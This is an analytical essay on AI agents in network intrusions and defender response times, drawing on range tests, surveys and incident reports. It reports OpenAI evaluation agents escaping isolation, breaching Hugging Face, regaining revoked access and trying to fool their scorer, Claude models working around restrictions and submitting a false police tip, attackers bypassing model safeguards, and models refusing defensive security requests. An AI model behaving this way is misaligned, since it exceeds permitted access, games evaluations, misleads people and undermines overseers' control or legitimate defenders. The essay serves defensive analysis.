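To address some of these weaknesses, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in December's results. It has no planted route, and it simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. The models started with a connection to the network but no credentials for it. AISI told them only to gain administrator control of the research systems.

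The table gives AISI's results on both ranges. The times and costs come from Zorz.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
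| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model use, according to AISI figures that Constantin reports.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate on this range were below about 78%. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

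How the models worked is also evidence of autonomy. Unlike a script, they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own software when they needed it. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

OpenAI's formal threshold for such abilities is called "Critical". A model meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

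Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This may not conflict with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a real company might have.

An ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same results with the safeguards on. I don't take much comfort from this, because all four of CrowdStrike's groups got around the safeguards on the models they used. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches issued since September 2026.

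The configuration error is a bigger problem for the result because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is so far good evidence that agents can take over a network once they can reach its internal services, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

Other differences from a real company could have made the range easier or harder to attack. The range had no cloud identity services, which most organisations use and which can add their own checks. It also had no real users or forgotten old systems, which often let intruders in. AISI points out that the models might have done even better with a larger budget, a better harness or a person to guide them.

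No security team was on the network to stop the models, so they could take 15 or 42 hours. They showed that they could run a long attack alone, but not that they could finish one before a security team removed them from the network.

Irregular's results give some reason to doubt that they could. On its short network attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded 94% of the time. On its evasion exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. At least across this one change of model, agents seem to have improved more at breaking in than at avoiding notice.

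### The decisions people still make

In real campaigns, people still choose whom to attack. The operators of 2025 entered each target themselves, and even in the ranges, AISI set the goal. The obvious exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation rather than a criminal campaign.

People also set up the harness, get around the model's safeguards and pay the bills. Afterwards, someone has to use what the agents have taken. The spies of 2025 seem to have passed their access on to other teams. Criminals profit from stolen credentials only when someone sells them or uses them for fraud, and someone has to demand and collect a ransom. Agents could help with much of this, but the evidence from these campaigns covers only breaking in, spreading and stealing.

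These decisions do little to slow an attack between the intruder's first access and the harm, which is the period that matters to defenders and the one the timing condition covers. A criminal might spend a week choosing a hospital before that period begins, or a month selling its patient records after it ends.

Human approvals in the middle of an attack give defenders extra time. In the 2025 campaign, a person had to agree before Claude used stolen credentials to spread and before it took the final selection of data. Attackers can drop these checks once they trust the agent enough. According to Bot Mutiny, the four groups that CrowdStrike traced had already found ways to let their campaigns run by themselves for relatively long periods. The models in Zero Energy had no person to ask for approval.

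An attacker who lets an agent act without approval has to accept the risk of mistakes. The agent may try a password it made up and alert the security team, or ruin the files the attacker hoped to hold for ransom. As models become more reliable, that risk will shrink, and attackers will have less reason to make agents wait for approval.

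## What changes when software grants and holds access

An agent that no longer waits for its operator's approval may still need approval from someone at the company it is attacking. If the owner of the contracts folder at Nadia's company must approve each request for access, an intruder who asks under Nadia's name at 3 a.m. gets no answer before 9. The argument's third premise is that companies are removing such waits, because their identity systems increasingly grant access without human involvement.

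Software does seem to be granting and holding access. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because "act" could mean paying a supplier or booking a meeting room. Existing access is probably a bigger problem than new access. Agents and other programs already hold a great deal of it, often unmonitored, and companies are slow to revoke it.

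### Approvals, borrowed logins and forgotten accounts

Suppose the purchasing agent needs last year's contracts to compare prices, and the access system has a rule that purchasing tools may read contracts. The system approves the request in a second, so an intruder who controls the agent can attack faster. Automatic approval gives the intruder wider access only if the rules are loose, because a strict rule refuses an intruder's requests as reliably as anyone else's. A help-desk bot that judges each case is less predictable than a fixed rule.

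If Nadia lends the agent her own login, an attack becomes harder to stop, though no faster. An analyst who sees her account open 400 contracts has to find Nadia and ask whether she did it, her agent did it, or neither. If the analyst disables the account to be safe, Nadia also loses her email.

AI agents commonly share credentials. In June 2026, VentureBeat surveyed organisations with more than 100 employees. Of the 107 respondents, 69% had agents that shared credentials, and only 32% gave each agent its own identity with limited rights. With so few respondents, the 69% could be off by about nine points in either direction, even if the sample were random.

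Agents also accumulate privileges. In March the purchasing agent gets access to the payroll for an audit, and in June it gets the right to approve orders while a manager is on leave. The audit ends and the manager comes back, but nobody removes either right, because nothing stops working if they stay. An intruder who takes over the agent in November can use both. This makes the attack wider and somewhat faster, because the intruder doesn't have to gain those privileges first. People also keep old privileges when they change departments. In a survey by Akeyless, a company that sells tools for managing credentials, more than two-thirds of organisations suspected that agents had accessed data beyond their intended scope. Suspicions are weak evidence of what happened, but they suggest that many companies can't tell what data their agents have accessed.

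Some accounts have no named owner, perhaps because the engineer who set up the agent has left. Nobody notices when such an account behaves strangely, and an analyst who wants to disable it at night can't find out what will break. This makes an attack harder to stop, mainly because it takes longer to detect the attack and decide how to respond. Mastrogiacomo points to agents built into other companies' products. These agents work with a firm's data but never appear in its list of approved identities, so the firm cannot give them an owner.

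The number of accounts that need owners is growing. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported growth in non-human identities such as service accounts, keys and bots. According to ITPro, the number of identities has doubled or tripled without matching growth in staff. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, covers a separate report, which warns that such identities are outgrowing the systems that track them. Growth alone doesn't mean a loss of control, though, because many keys that each have an owner and expire within an hour can be safer than a few forgotten ones.

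### Why a disabled user can keep working

Disabling Nadia's account doesn't necessarily end its access, because many services continue to accept the token from her last login. They check that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, but they don't check with the login service that her account is still active. Doing so on every click would slow everything down, and a fault in the login service would then stop work across the whole company.

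Suppose an intruder steals a 60-minute token at minute 0, just after the login service issues it. The security team responds quickly and disables the account at minute 12, but services that don't recheck will accept the token for another 48 minutes. If copying the customer records takes 30 minutes, as in the earlier example, the intruder gets them all, even though the team logged a 12-minute response. In the timing condition, action time therefore has to run until access ends at minute 60.

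The example's 60-minute token lifetime is realistic. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, gave access tokens a random default lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes, and Okta's default was one hour. Microsoft also offered continuous access evaluation, in which the login service notifies other services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. According to Microsoft, these notices could take up to 15 minutes to arrive, so access in the example would end by minute 27 instead of minute 60. Not every service supports the feature. When both the client application and the service do, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that they don't need to expire quickly if the service is notified of problems.

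Late revocation makes an attack harder to stop, even after the token expires. An intruder with enough privileges can use the remaining 48 minutes of a one-hour token to create a new account, which will still work at minute 61. Many programs use keys with no expiry date, which work until somebody revokes them.

### How fast companies can shut down their own agents

Columbus lists "agent revocation time", the time an organisation needs to shut down one of its own agents, among six measures that might replace breakout time. CrowdStrike is abandoning breakout time because it considers attacks too fast for the measure to be useful. Defenders can improve agent revocation time, unlike breakout time, and it matters both when an intruder has taken over an agent and when the agent has gone wrong by itself.

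Most companies seem to need hours to revoke a rogue AI agent's access. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, found that 26% of companies could do so within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Among the companies that Okta classed as advanced, half could revoke access within minutes. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey with a stricter test, in which 32% still said they could both detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. Akeyless's respondents gave much longer times. They estimated an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and then nearly a week to contain the incident and repair the damage.

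These results conflict less than they seem. Okta's question covers only the time after a company knows it has a rogue agent, while Akeyless's also covers detection and cleanup. Both firms sell products that would shorten these times, so they benefit from worrying results. But the companies surveyed may also overrate themselves, since most have probably never tried to shut down an agent in an emergency. A NewCore survey, reported in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026), suggests that shutdowns would be slow partly because most companies cannot revoke an agent's access in a single step. Borrowed identities and missing owners make revocation harder.

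Many companies have already had trouble with AI agents. Livingston (2026), in *The AI agent kill switch problem*, reports that an agent has led to a security incident at 41% of organisations. VentureBeat's figure is 54%, but it includes near-misses. In the survey that SecureWorld reports, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with 29% suffering measurable harm and 36% catching the problem in time. The 29% is the most useful of these numbers for judging damage, though it doesn't separate serious harm, such as a leaked customer list, from minor harm, such as an embarrassing email.

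### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of agents misusing access had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents instead began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this activity.

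The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder reached internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

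On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Credentials are easy to copy, so these were soon available to hundreds of agents. They already carried the right to add material to the platform and nobody had revoked them, so no identity system had to approve anything new. The exposed credentials played a large part, but the agents would not have got so far without also using software flaws that nobody had known about. Once inside, the agents collected more credentials, including some for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging.

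OpenAI had trouble withdrawing access even on its own network. It had given many agents the same credential for an internal service, so the service's log could show that an agent had acted but not which one. On 5 July, after agents had taken administrator rights over the service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. On 19 July agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

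The people involved had more time than the 13 hours suggest. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop it. Requiring human approval would not have helped much that day, because the staff saw the unusual activity, did not understand what it meant, and let the agents continue. Speed mattered much more after 11 July, since defenders would have had to understand the intrusion and respond within a Saturday.

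No one knew whose agents they were, either. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not name the attacker or the model. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert on its network on 19 July led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

The case also gives a rare real figure for agent revocation time. OpenAI stopped the active evaluation runs soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but it then found one more copy running and shut it down on 29 July. The full shutdown therefore took ten days, at a company that knows far more about its agents than most businesses do.

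METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, sent three people to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks, out of 898 in the evaluation, that none of its models had ever solved.

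In its first public statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had read over a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably better. Their brief did not include assessing OpenAI's security. They had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

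The scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Criminals and spies usually avoid damage that brings them no benefit, but defenders can't count on an agent in this state to do the same.

### Claude on real websites

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed much milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and gotten around limits in a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

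In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it came to a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip with made-up information. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

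Claude needed no stolen credential to send the tip, because anyone may fill in a tip form. Its limits were in its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. A file server refuses Nadia if she lacks the privilege, whatever she intends, but an instruction has no such barrier behind it and covers only what its author thought of.

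Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training and has switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. These cases provide little evidence about speed, since a slow agent could have sent the same tip, but they provide better evidence about detection. Anthropic has as much reason as anyone to watch Claude closely, and it still took months to find and report one false message that Claude had sent to the police.

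### The case for automatic control

Companies were not necessarily safer when people made these decisions. Help-desk staff also fall for impostors, and human approval adds little protection if the person doesn't check who is asking. Clorox, the maker of cleaning products, sued the contractor Cognizant in 2025, alleging that help-desk staff had given passwords to a caller without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses from the attack that followed at about $380 million. Cognizant rejected the blame and said that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow help-desk service.

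People are also slow to take access away. Suppose managers at Nadia's company review everybody's privileges every 90 days. An unnecessary privilege will last 45 days on average before anyone looks at it, and a busy manager may then approve the whole list without reading it. Software that compares privileges with personnel records every night would remove many of the unnecessary ones within a day. It can also replace a key every hour, which no administrator would do by hand.

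People are still involved in the process, and they can take their time when deciding whether to deploy an agent. In the survey reported by SecureWorld, 67.8% of organisations said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped the deployment of an agent.

The premise is therefore true, but it treats automatically granting access and automatically withdrawing it as one thing, though their risks differ. Software that wrongly grants access may cause permanent harm. If it wrongly withdraws access, Nadia usually loses a morning's work, although the harm could be much greater if she were a nurse who needed a patient's file. For most office accounts, a company could let software withdraw access at once and still require a person to approve any unusual grant.

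## How long attacks take and how long defenders take

Software that cuts off access immediately will occasionally lock out legitimate users, which is worth accepting only if minutes matter. Most of the evidence that minutes matter comes from companies that sell security products, and their figures show intruders getting much faster. Few victims have published their own response times, and those that did took so long that even an intruder working at an ordinary human pace would probably have finished before they responded.

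### What security companies measure

The best-known figure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) publishes every year. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, times the handover from the criminals who break in to those who take over the access. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and response team, times the theft of data. Columbus compared these measures in November 2026 and added two that concern AI agents directly.

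| Measure | What it times | Figure | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access to first lateral movement | 29 minutes in 2025 | Average for criminal intrusions | CrowdStrike |
| Breakout time | First access to first lateral movement | 27 seconds in 2025 | Fastest case | CrowdStrike |
| Handover time | One group's break-in to a second group's takeover | Over 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 | Median | Mandiant, in Columbus |
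| Data theft | First access to data leaving the network | 72 minutes, published in February 2026 | Fastest cases | Unit 42, in Columbus |
| Command rate | Commands in an hour | About 1,500 for agents, dozens for people, in 2026 | An executive's estimate | CrowdStrike, in Columbus |
| Decoy attack | One attack from start to finish | 12 minutes 42 seconds in July 2026 | Single case | Amazon, in Columbus |

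Breakout time was falling long before agents could run an intrusion. CrowdStrike's average was 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes for 2024. If the company calculated all its averages the same way, almost four-fifths of the drop to 29 minutes came before 2025. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected dates from September 2025, so people with better tools must account for most of the change.

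The average also doesn't show how widely breakout times vary. Breakouts of 27 seconds and 57 and a half minutes average 29 minutes, but a good security team might well stop the slower intruder and would have no chance against the faster one. The average also excludes intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those never had a breakout.

As far as CrowdStrike can tell, the 27-second case did not involve an agent either. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, had called it machine speed. At the company's conference in September 2026, he said that he had been wrong and that it was "human speed with better tools". He was arguing that agents are faster still. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told the same audience that there was "no gap left to measure". That is hard to reconcile with an average of 29 minutes, or with the case of the agent in Argentina. That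 agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it, but it needed another 17 minutes to get five scrambled passwords from the server that controlled the network's logins.

The fall in handover times, from eight hours to 22 seconds, looks the most alarming but probably has the least to do with AI. Mandiant attributes it partly to a change in how access brokers, the criminals who break in, work with their partners. They now install the software their partners will need before handing over access, so the partners have little left to do. A security team used to have most of a working day to deal with a minor-looking break-in before a more dangerous group arrived, and now it has to treat the minor break-in as the start of a serious one.

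Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes comes closest to the time to harm in the timing condition, because a company cannot take back data that has left its network. But it describes only the fastest cases the team investigated, so a typical theft took longer. A year earlier, the fastest cases took about four times as long, nearly five hours. The 72 minutes is not a lower limit, because CrowdStrike saw data begin to leave within four minutes in one intrusion.

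On the evening of 29 October 2026, cryptocurrency worth billions disappeared from the exchange Binance in about twenty minutes, according to *Inbraak bij eSignFlow en miljarden weg bij Binance* (Lahousse, 2026), a Dutch-language weekly round-up of security news. That time covers only the disappearance of the money, and the thieves may have spent far longer getting into a position to take it.

Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said the company had caught an AI agent completing a full attack on a decoy, a system that exists only to attract intruders and record what they do. The agent made no syntax errors in 94 recorded events and could respond in less than half a second, faster than a person could take in what was on the screen. That reaction time is good evidence that software was choosing the steps. The attack's total time of under 13 minutes is weaker evidence of how long a real company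 would have to respond, because a decoy has to be possible to break into, nobody was trying to throw the agent out, and Amazon picked this one case for a conference speech.

A government laboratory measured a time of the same order. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX, one of the agent frameworks used in the autumn's attacks, on an outdated server for storing program code. ARTEX took over the server in 35 minutes at a cost of €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). An up-to-date server might have taken much longer to break into, but many real servers are outdated.

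### Fast commands and slower attacks

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike put an agent's speed at 1,500 commands an hour, which is one every 2.4 seconds, but didn't say which agents or intrusions the figure came from. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports a similar contrast between people and agents in some of the attacks Unit 42 investigated, where the median gap between two commands was 23.9 seconds for human attackers and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. The people and agents seem to have worked on the same victims, so easier targets are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

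Unit 42's agents were therefore about seventeen times faster from one command to the next. This doesn't make a whole attack seventeen times faster, because an agent may need more commands. If a skilled intruder reached the customer records in 200 commands, and an agent needed 2,000 because it explored more dead ends, the intruder would take 80 minutes and the agent 47 at Unit 42's median gaps between commands. Some steps, such as copying a large database over a slow connection, also take the same time for both.

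In one recent campaign that used ARTEX, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, faster than any group of people could type. In several of the resulting break-ins, the intruders gained high privileges within three hours of the first attempt, which is quick but leaves a security team time to act. An organisation that watches its login records should also notice thousands of failed logins a minute.

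The fastest run on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, took more than five hours. That is probably a better guide than Amazon's decoy to how long an attack on a well-maintained network would take, although nothing in the test rewarded speed.

Some attackers who use AI agents take months. A small group used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Each break-in may have been fast, but the campaign lasted two and a half months, so an agency attacked in December could in principle have warned one attacked in February.

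The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which does not sell security products, agrees with the companies that attacks are getting faster. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that agent frameworks increase the speed and scale of intrusions without changing the methods or the weaknesses that attackers use. CISA has responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, at state and local governments and in critical infrastructure.

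Scale may turn out to be the harder problem for defenders. The security company SOCRadar examined the server of a French-speaking criminal whose agent had attacked 19,979 installations of a data-analysis program. Lahousse reports that the agent took over 1,093 of them, and that the model cost about $27 according to the criminal's own accounts, or two and a half cents per victim. The victims' costs don't fall in the same way, because someone has to investigate each break-in and only a limited number of people can do that.

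Demand for incident responders is already rising. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks warn that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload, according to *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026). Palo Alto Networks sells incident response, but its warning makes sense, because a company that waits two days for an investigator will take more than two days to respond, however quickly the investigator works.

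### The 1-10-60 rule

CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in 10 and remediate it in 60. Remediation means removing the intruder and repairing what they changed. If the three steps happen one after another, they would take 71 minutes in total.

At the average breakout time in the 2018 report, a team that followed the 1-10-60 rule would have finished 47 minutes before the intruder moved to a second machine. It would have finished 23 minutes too late in 2024 and 42 minutes too late in 2025. Meyers told Columbus his team had concluded that "1-10-60 is kind of dead".

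Against the average intruder, only the 60-minute goal is too slow. A team that detects and investigates an intrusion within 11 minutes still has 18 minutes before the average breakout. That is too little time to clean up a network, but isolating a machine or disabling an account can take seconds, and the rest of the work can follow later. The team would also have to stop any stolen tokens from working. For an average intrusion, a defender could keep the first two goals and replace the third with a much shorter one for containment.

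In the fastest cases, an intruder can reach a second machine in 27 seconds, before the one minute that the rule allows for detection is up. A person could not respond in time to prevent that movement but might still prevent the theft that follows.

Either way, the rule asks for far more than the victims with published times have managed.

### The breach at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

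The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) relies on volunteers who look for security flaws alongside their regular jobs, according to DIVD's *Meet our Team*. On Monday, 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of the institute's ticketing system, and AI agents then ran the rest of the attack.

DIVD published how long each stage of its response took, and Columbus gives the times.

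| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 19 minutes | 1% |
| Mounting a first response, including a containment plan | 19 hours | 67% |
| Containing the attack | 9 hours | 32% |

DIVD said the agents went from an ordinary account to full control of the system "in seconds" (Muncaster, 2026, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*). From there they reached other services and copied data, including volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly their contact details.

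But a slower attack would also have succeeded. If a human intruder had taken ten hours to do the same things, the institute would still have been working on its plan when the data was taken, and would have contained the attack 18 hours later. Even an intruder who took twenty hours would have finished eight hours before containment. The agents' speed could have decided the outcome only if the institute had responded within minutes or a few hours.

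The alarm came after 19 minutes, and the volunteers spent most of the following 28 hours organising. They had to work out a plan and assemble in person to contain the attack. Reading the logs twice as fast would have saved little of that time. A company with a security team on duty around the clock would have avoided some of the delay.

Although DIVD responded slowly, the attackers did not get deeper into its systems. The institute credits this to "proper network segmentation" and its team's actions after detection. Segmentation divides a network into parts with barriers between them, so an intruder who controls the ticketing system doesn't automatically reach the rest. The barriers work from the start of an attack, which makes them especially useful to an organisation whose staff are at another job.

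The 19-minute detection time is in some doubt, though this doesn't affect the 28 hours that followed. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, but Muncaster dates the first suspicious activity to 24 September. If both dates were right, detection would have taken three days. A mix-up is more likely, because DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, published its first post about the breach on 24 September. Columbus also calls the 19 minutes a "mean time to detect", an odd label for one incident, so it may be an average over several alerts.

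### Delays at other organisations

Professionals can be almost as slow as volunteers. A timeline in NCC Group's *The first 72 hours of an incident* starts at 18:00 on a Friday. Three hours later, after the responders have agreed a budget with the client and received the first data, an incident handler and two analysts hold an opening meeting with the client's team. A timeline in VMware Carbon Black's *Surviving a Major Cyber Incident* starts at the same hour and seems to describe the same case. At hour 16.5, the client agrees to cut off internet access, after the responders have presented several options and how each might affect the business.

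That is close to DIVD's 19 hours, even though these responders are professionals. Part of the delay may have been deliberate, since NCC Group mentions the debate over whether to contain an intruder at once or study the intrusion first. But the client also had to decide whether to take its own company off the internet. Faster analysis would have brought that decision forward, but it would still have been hard to make.

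Tim Burke, who runs a consulting firm, told Muncaster that organisations should know in advance who has the authority to take such steps. This would remove a delay that detection software cannot. For example, if only one director may disconnect the company and that director is on a flight, the response has to wait until the plane lands.

In other cases, detection takes nearly all the time. More than 120 Belgian local authorities use eSignFlow to sign documents digitally. According to Lahousse, its supplier reported that an intruder had access from 03:48 on Thursday 22 October 2026 and that the company discovered this at 09:30 on Friday. The intruder's access ended at 11:17 that day, so detection took almost 30 of the 31 and a half hours. The intruder got in through a management page that anyone could reach from the internet.

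Some organisations cannot detect an intruder at all. Lahousse (2026), in *Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix*, reports that an official inquiry into the 2025 break-in at the Dutch public prosecution service found that nobody was monitoring the remote-access systems the attackers entered. The attackers had left themselves a way back in by 19 June 2025 at the latest. The Dutch intelligence services and cyber security centre have since asked organisations to keep their logs in one place for at least six months, because victims often have none to hand over. Without monitoring, organisations depend on luck or an outsider's warning to discover an intruder, so even a very slow attacker can go undetected.

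Patching takes even longer. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, showing that 86% to 97% of their open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. These shares are high partly because the data count only open flaws, so a flaw that a company fixes within a week soon drops out. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws a week, fixes 90 of them after a week and never fixes the other ten. After three years, about 87% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old. The figures therefore don't prove that firms are slow to fix most flaws, but they do show that an attacker can find many old ones, and an agent that can search cheaply for a long time is well suited to finding them.

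Even a firm that patches promptly may be too late to protect itself against new flaws. Mandiant estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw seven days before a patch exists, on average, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. CERT-EU concludes that exploitation "typically occurs before a patch exists". The average doesn't establish what is typical, because a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months would make it much earlier. CrowdStrike's figure for exploitation before public disclosure is 42%, which is less than half. Patching cannot protect the first victims of those flaws, who depend on barriers inside the network and a quick response.

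### Hugging Face's investigation

Defenders can use AI to respond faster. In the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates real signals from everyday noise in security alerts. It then had to find out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. An analyst who spent one minute on each event would need seven working weeks.

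Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the log. They helped reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. No human team did the same job for comparison, so the time saved is an estimate, but it is plausible because the task consists largely of reading logs.

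The time was saved during the investigation, after the intruder had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Faster analysis would have prevented that spread only if it had started sooner. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend alerts could previously wait longer. Such a delay would be easier to fix than slow analysis, and possibly more important.

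Hugging Face also lost time because of safeguards meant to stop attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters could not distinguish a victim's investigators from an intruder and blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says that it isn't arguing against safeguards.

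AI models' refusals may be a common problem for defenders, though the evidence is limited. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review (Siddik, July 2026), describes one study that used 2,390 tasks from a cyber-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Siddik points out that this is a single unreviewed study and doesn't show how often real responders are refused.

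A filter that looks only at a piece of malicious code cannot identify who sent it. Providers could instead let verified responders through with a pass. Siddik thinks the pass would have to come from an independent body, expire after a set time and be revocable. It would also be a credential that an intruder could steal. Running an open model avoids the wait for approval but also removes the provider's safeguards, for the responder and for anyone who gets into the responder's computer.

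### Why nobody can yet say who is faster

Siddik found no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work, and no comparable baseline for people working without AI. He concluded that the incident accounts available in July did not show a measured advantage for either side. Unit 42's figures for the gaps between commands have since provided a rough human baseline for attackers, but Hugging Face's estimate is still the only one for defenders.

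CrowdStrike's 29 minutes and DIVD's 28 hours are hard to compare. The first is an average over many criminal intrusions, measured to a point before any data is stolen, while the second is the experience of one group of volunteers. The ratio between them, nearly sixty to one, therefore doesn't show how much too slow defenders are in general. A bank with staff on duty at night might respond in 20 minutes, and a small firm might face an intruder who takes a week.

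To tell whether a response came too late, investigators need the attackers' and defenders' times from the same incident, counted from the same moment. DIVD's three figures nearly meet this requirement, but they don't include when the agents took the data. Even a perfect response at minute 19 would have saved nothing if the agents took everything in the first ten minutes, whereas a response that took half a day less would have saved some of the data if they were still copying it at hour 20.

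Tests on a cyber range could answer more of these questions than further incident reports. Testers could have the same security team defend the same network against an agent and against skilled people, then repeat the attacks with defensive software allowed to disable accounts by itself. They would learn how much of an agent's advantage remains when defenders respond, and which part of the response is worth shortening.

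Individual organisations can time each stage of their own response to see where they could save time. Instant detection would have saved DIVD only 19 minutes out of 28 hours, but it would have saved eSignFlow almost 30 hours.

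## Attacks that reach physical systems

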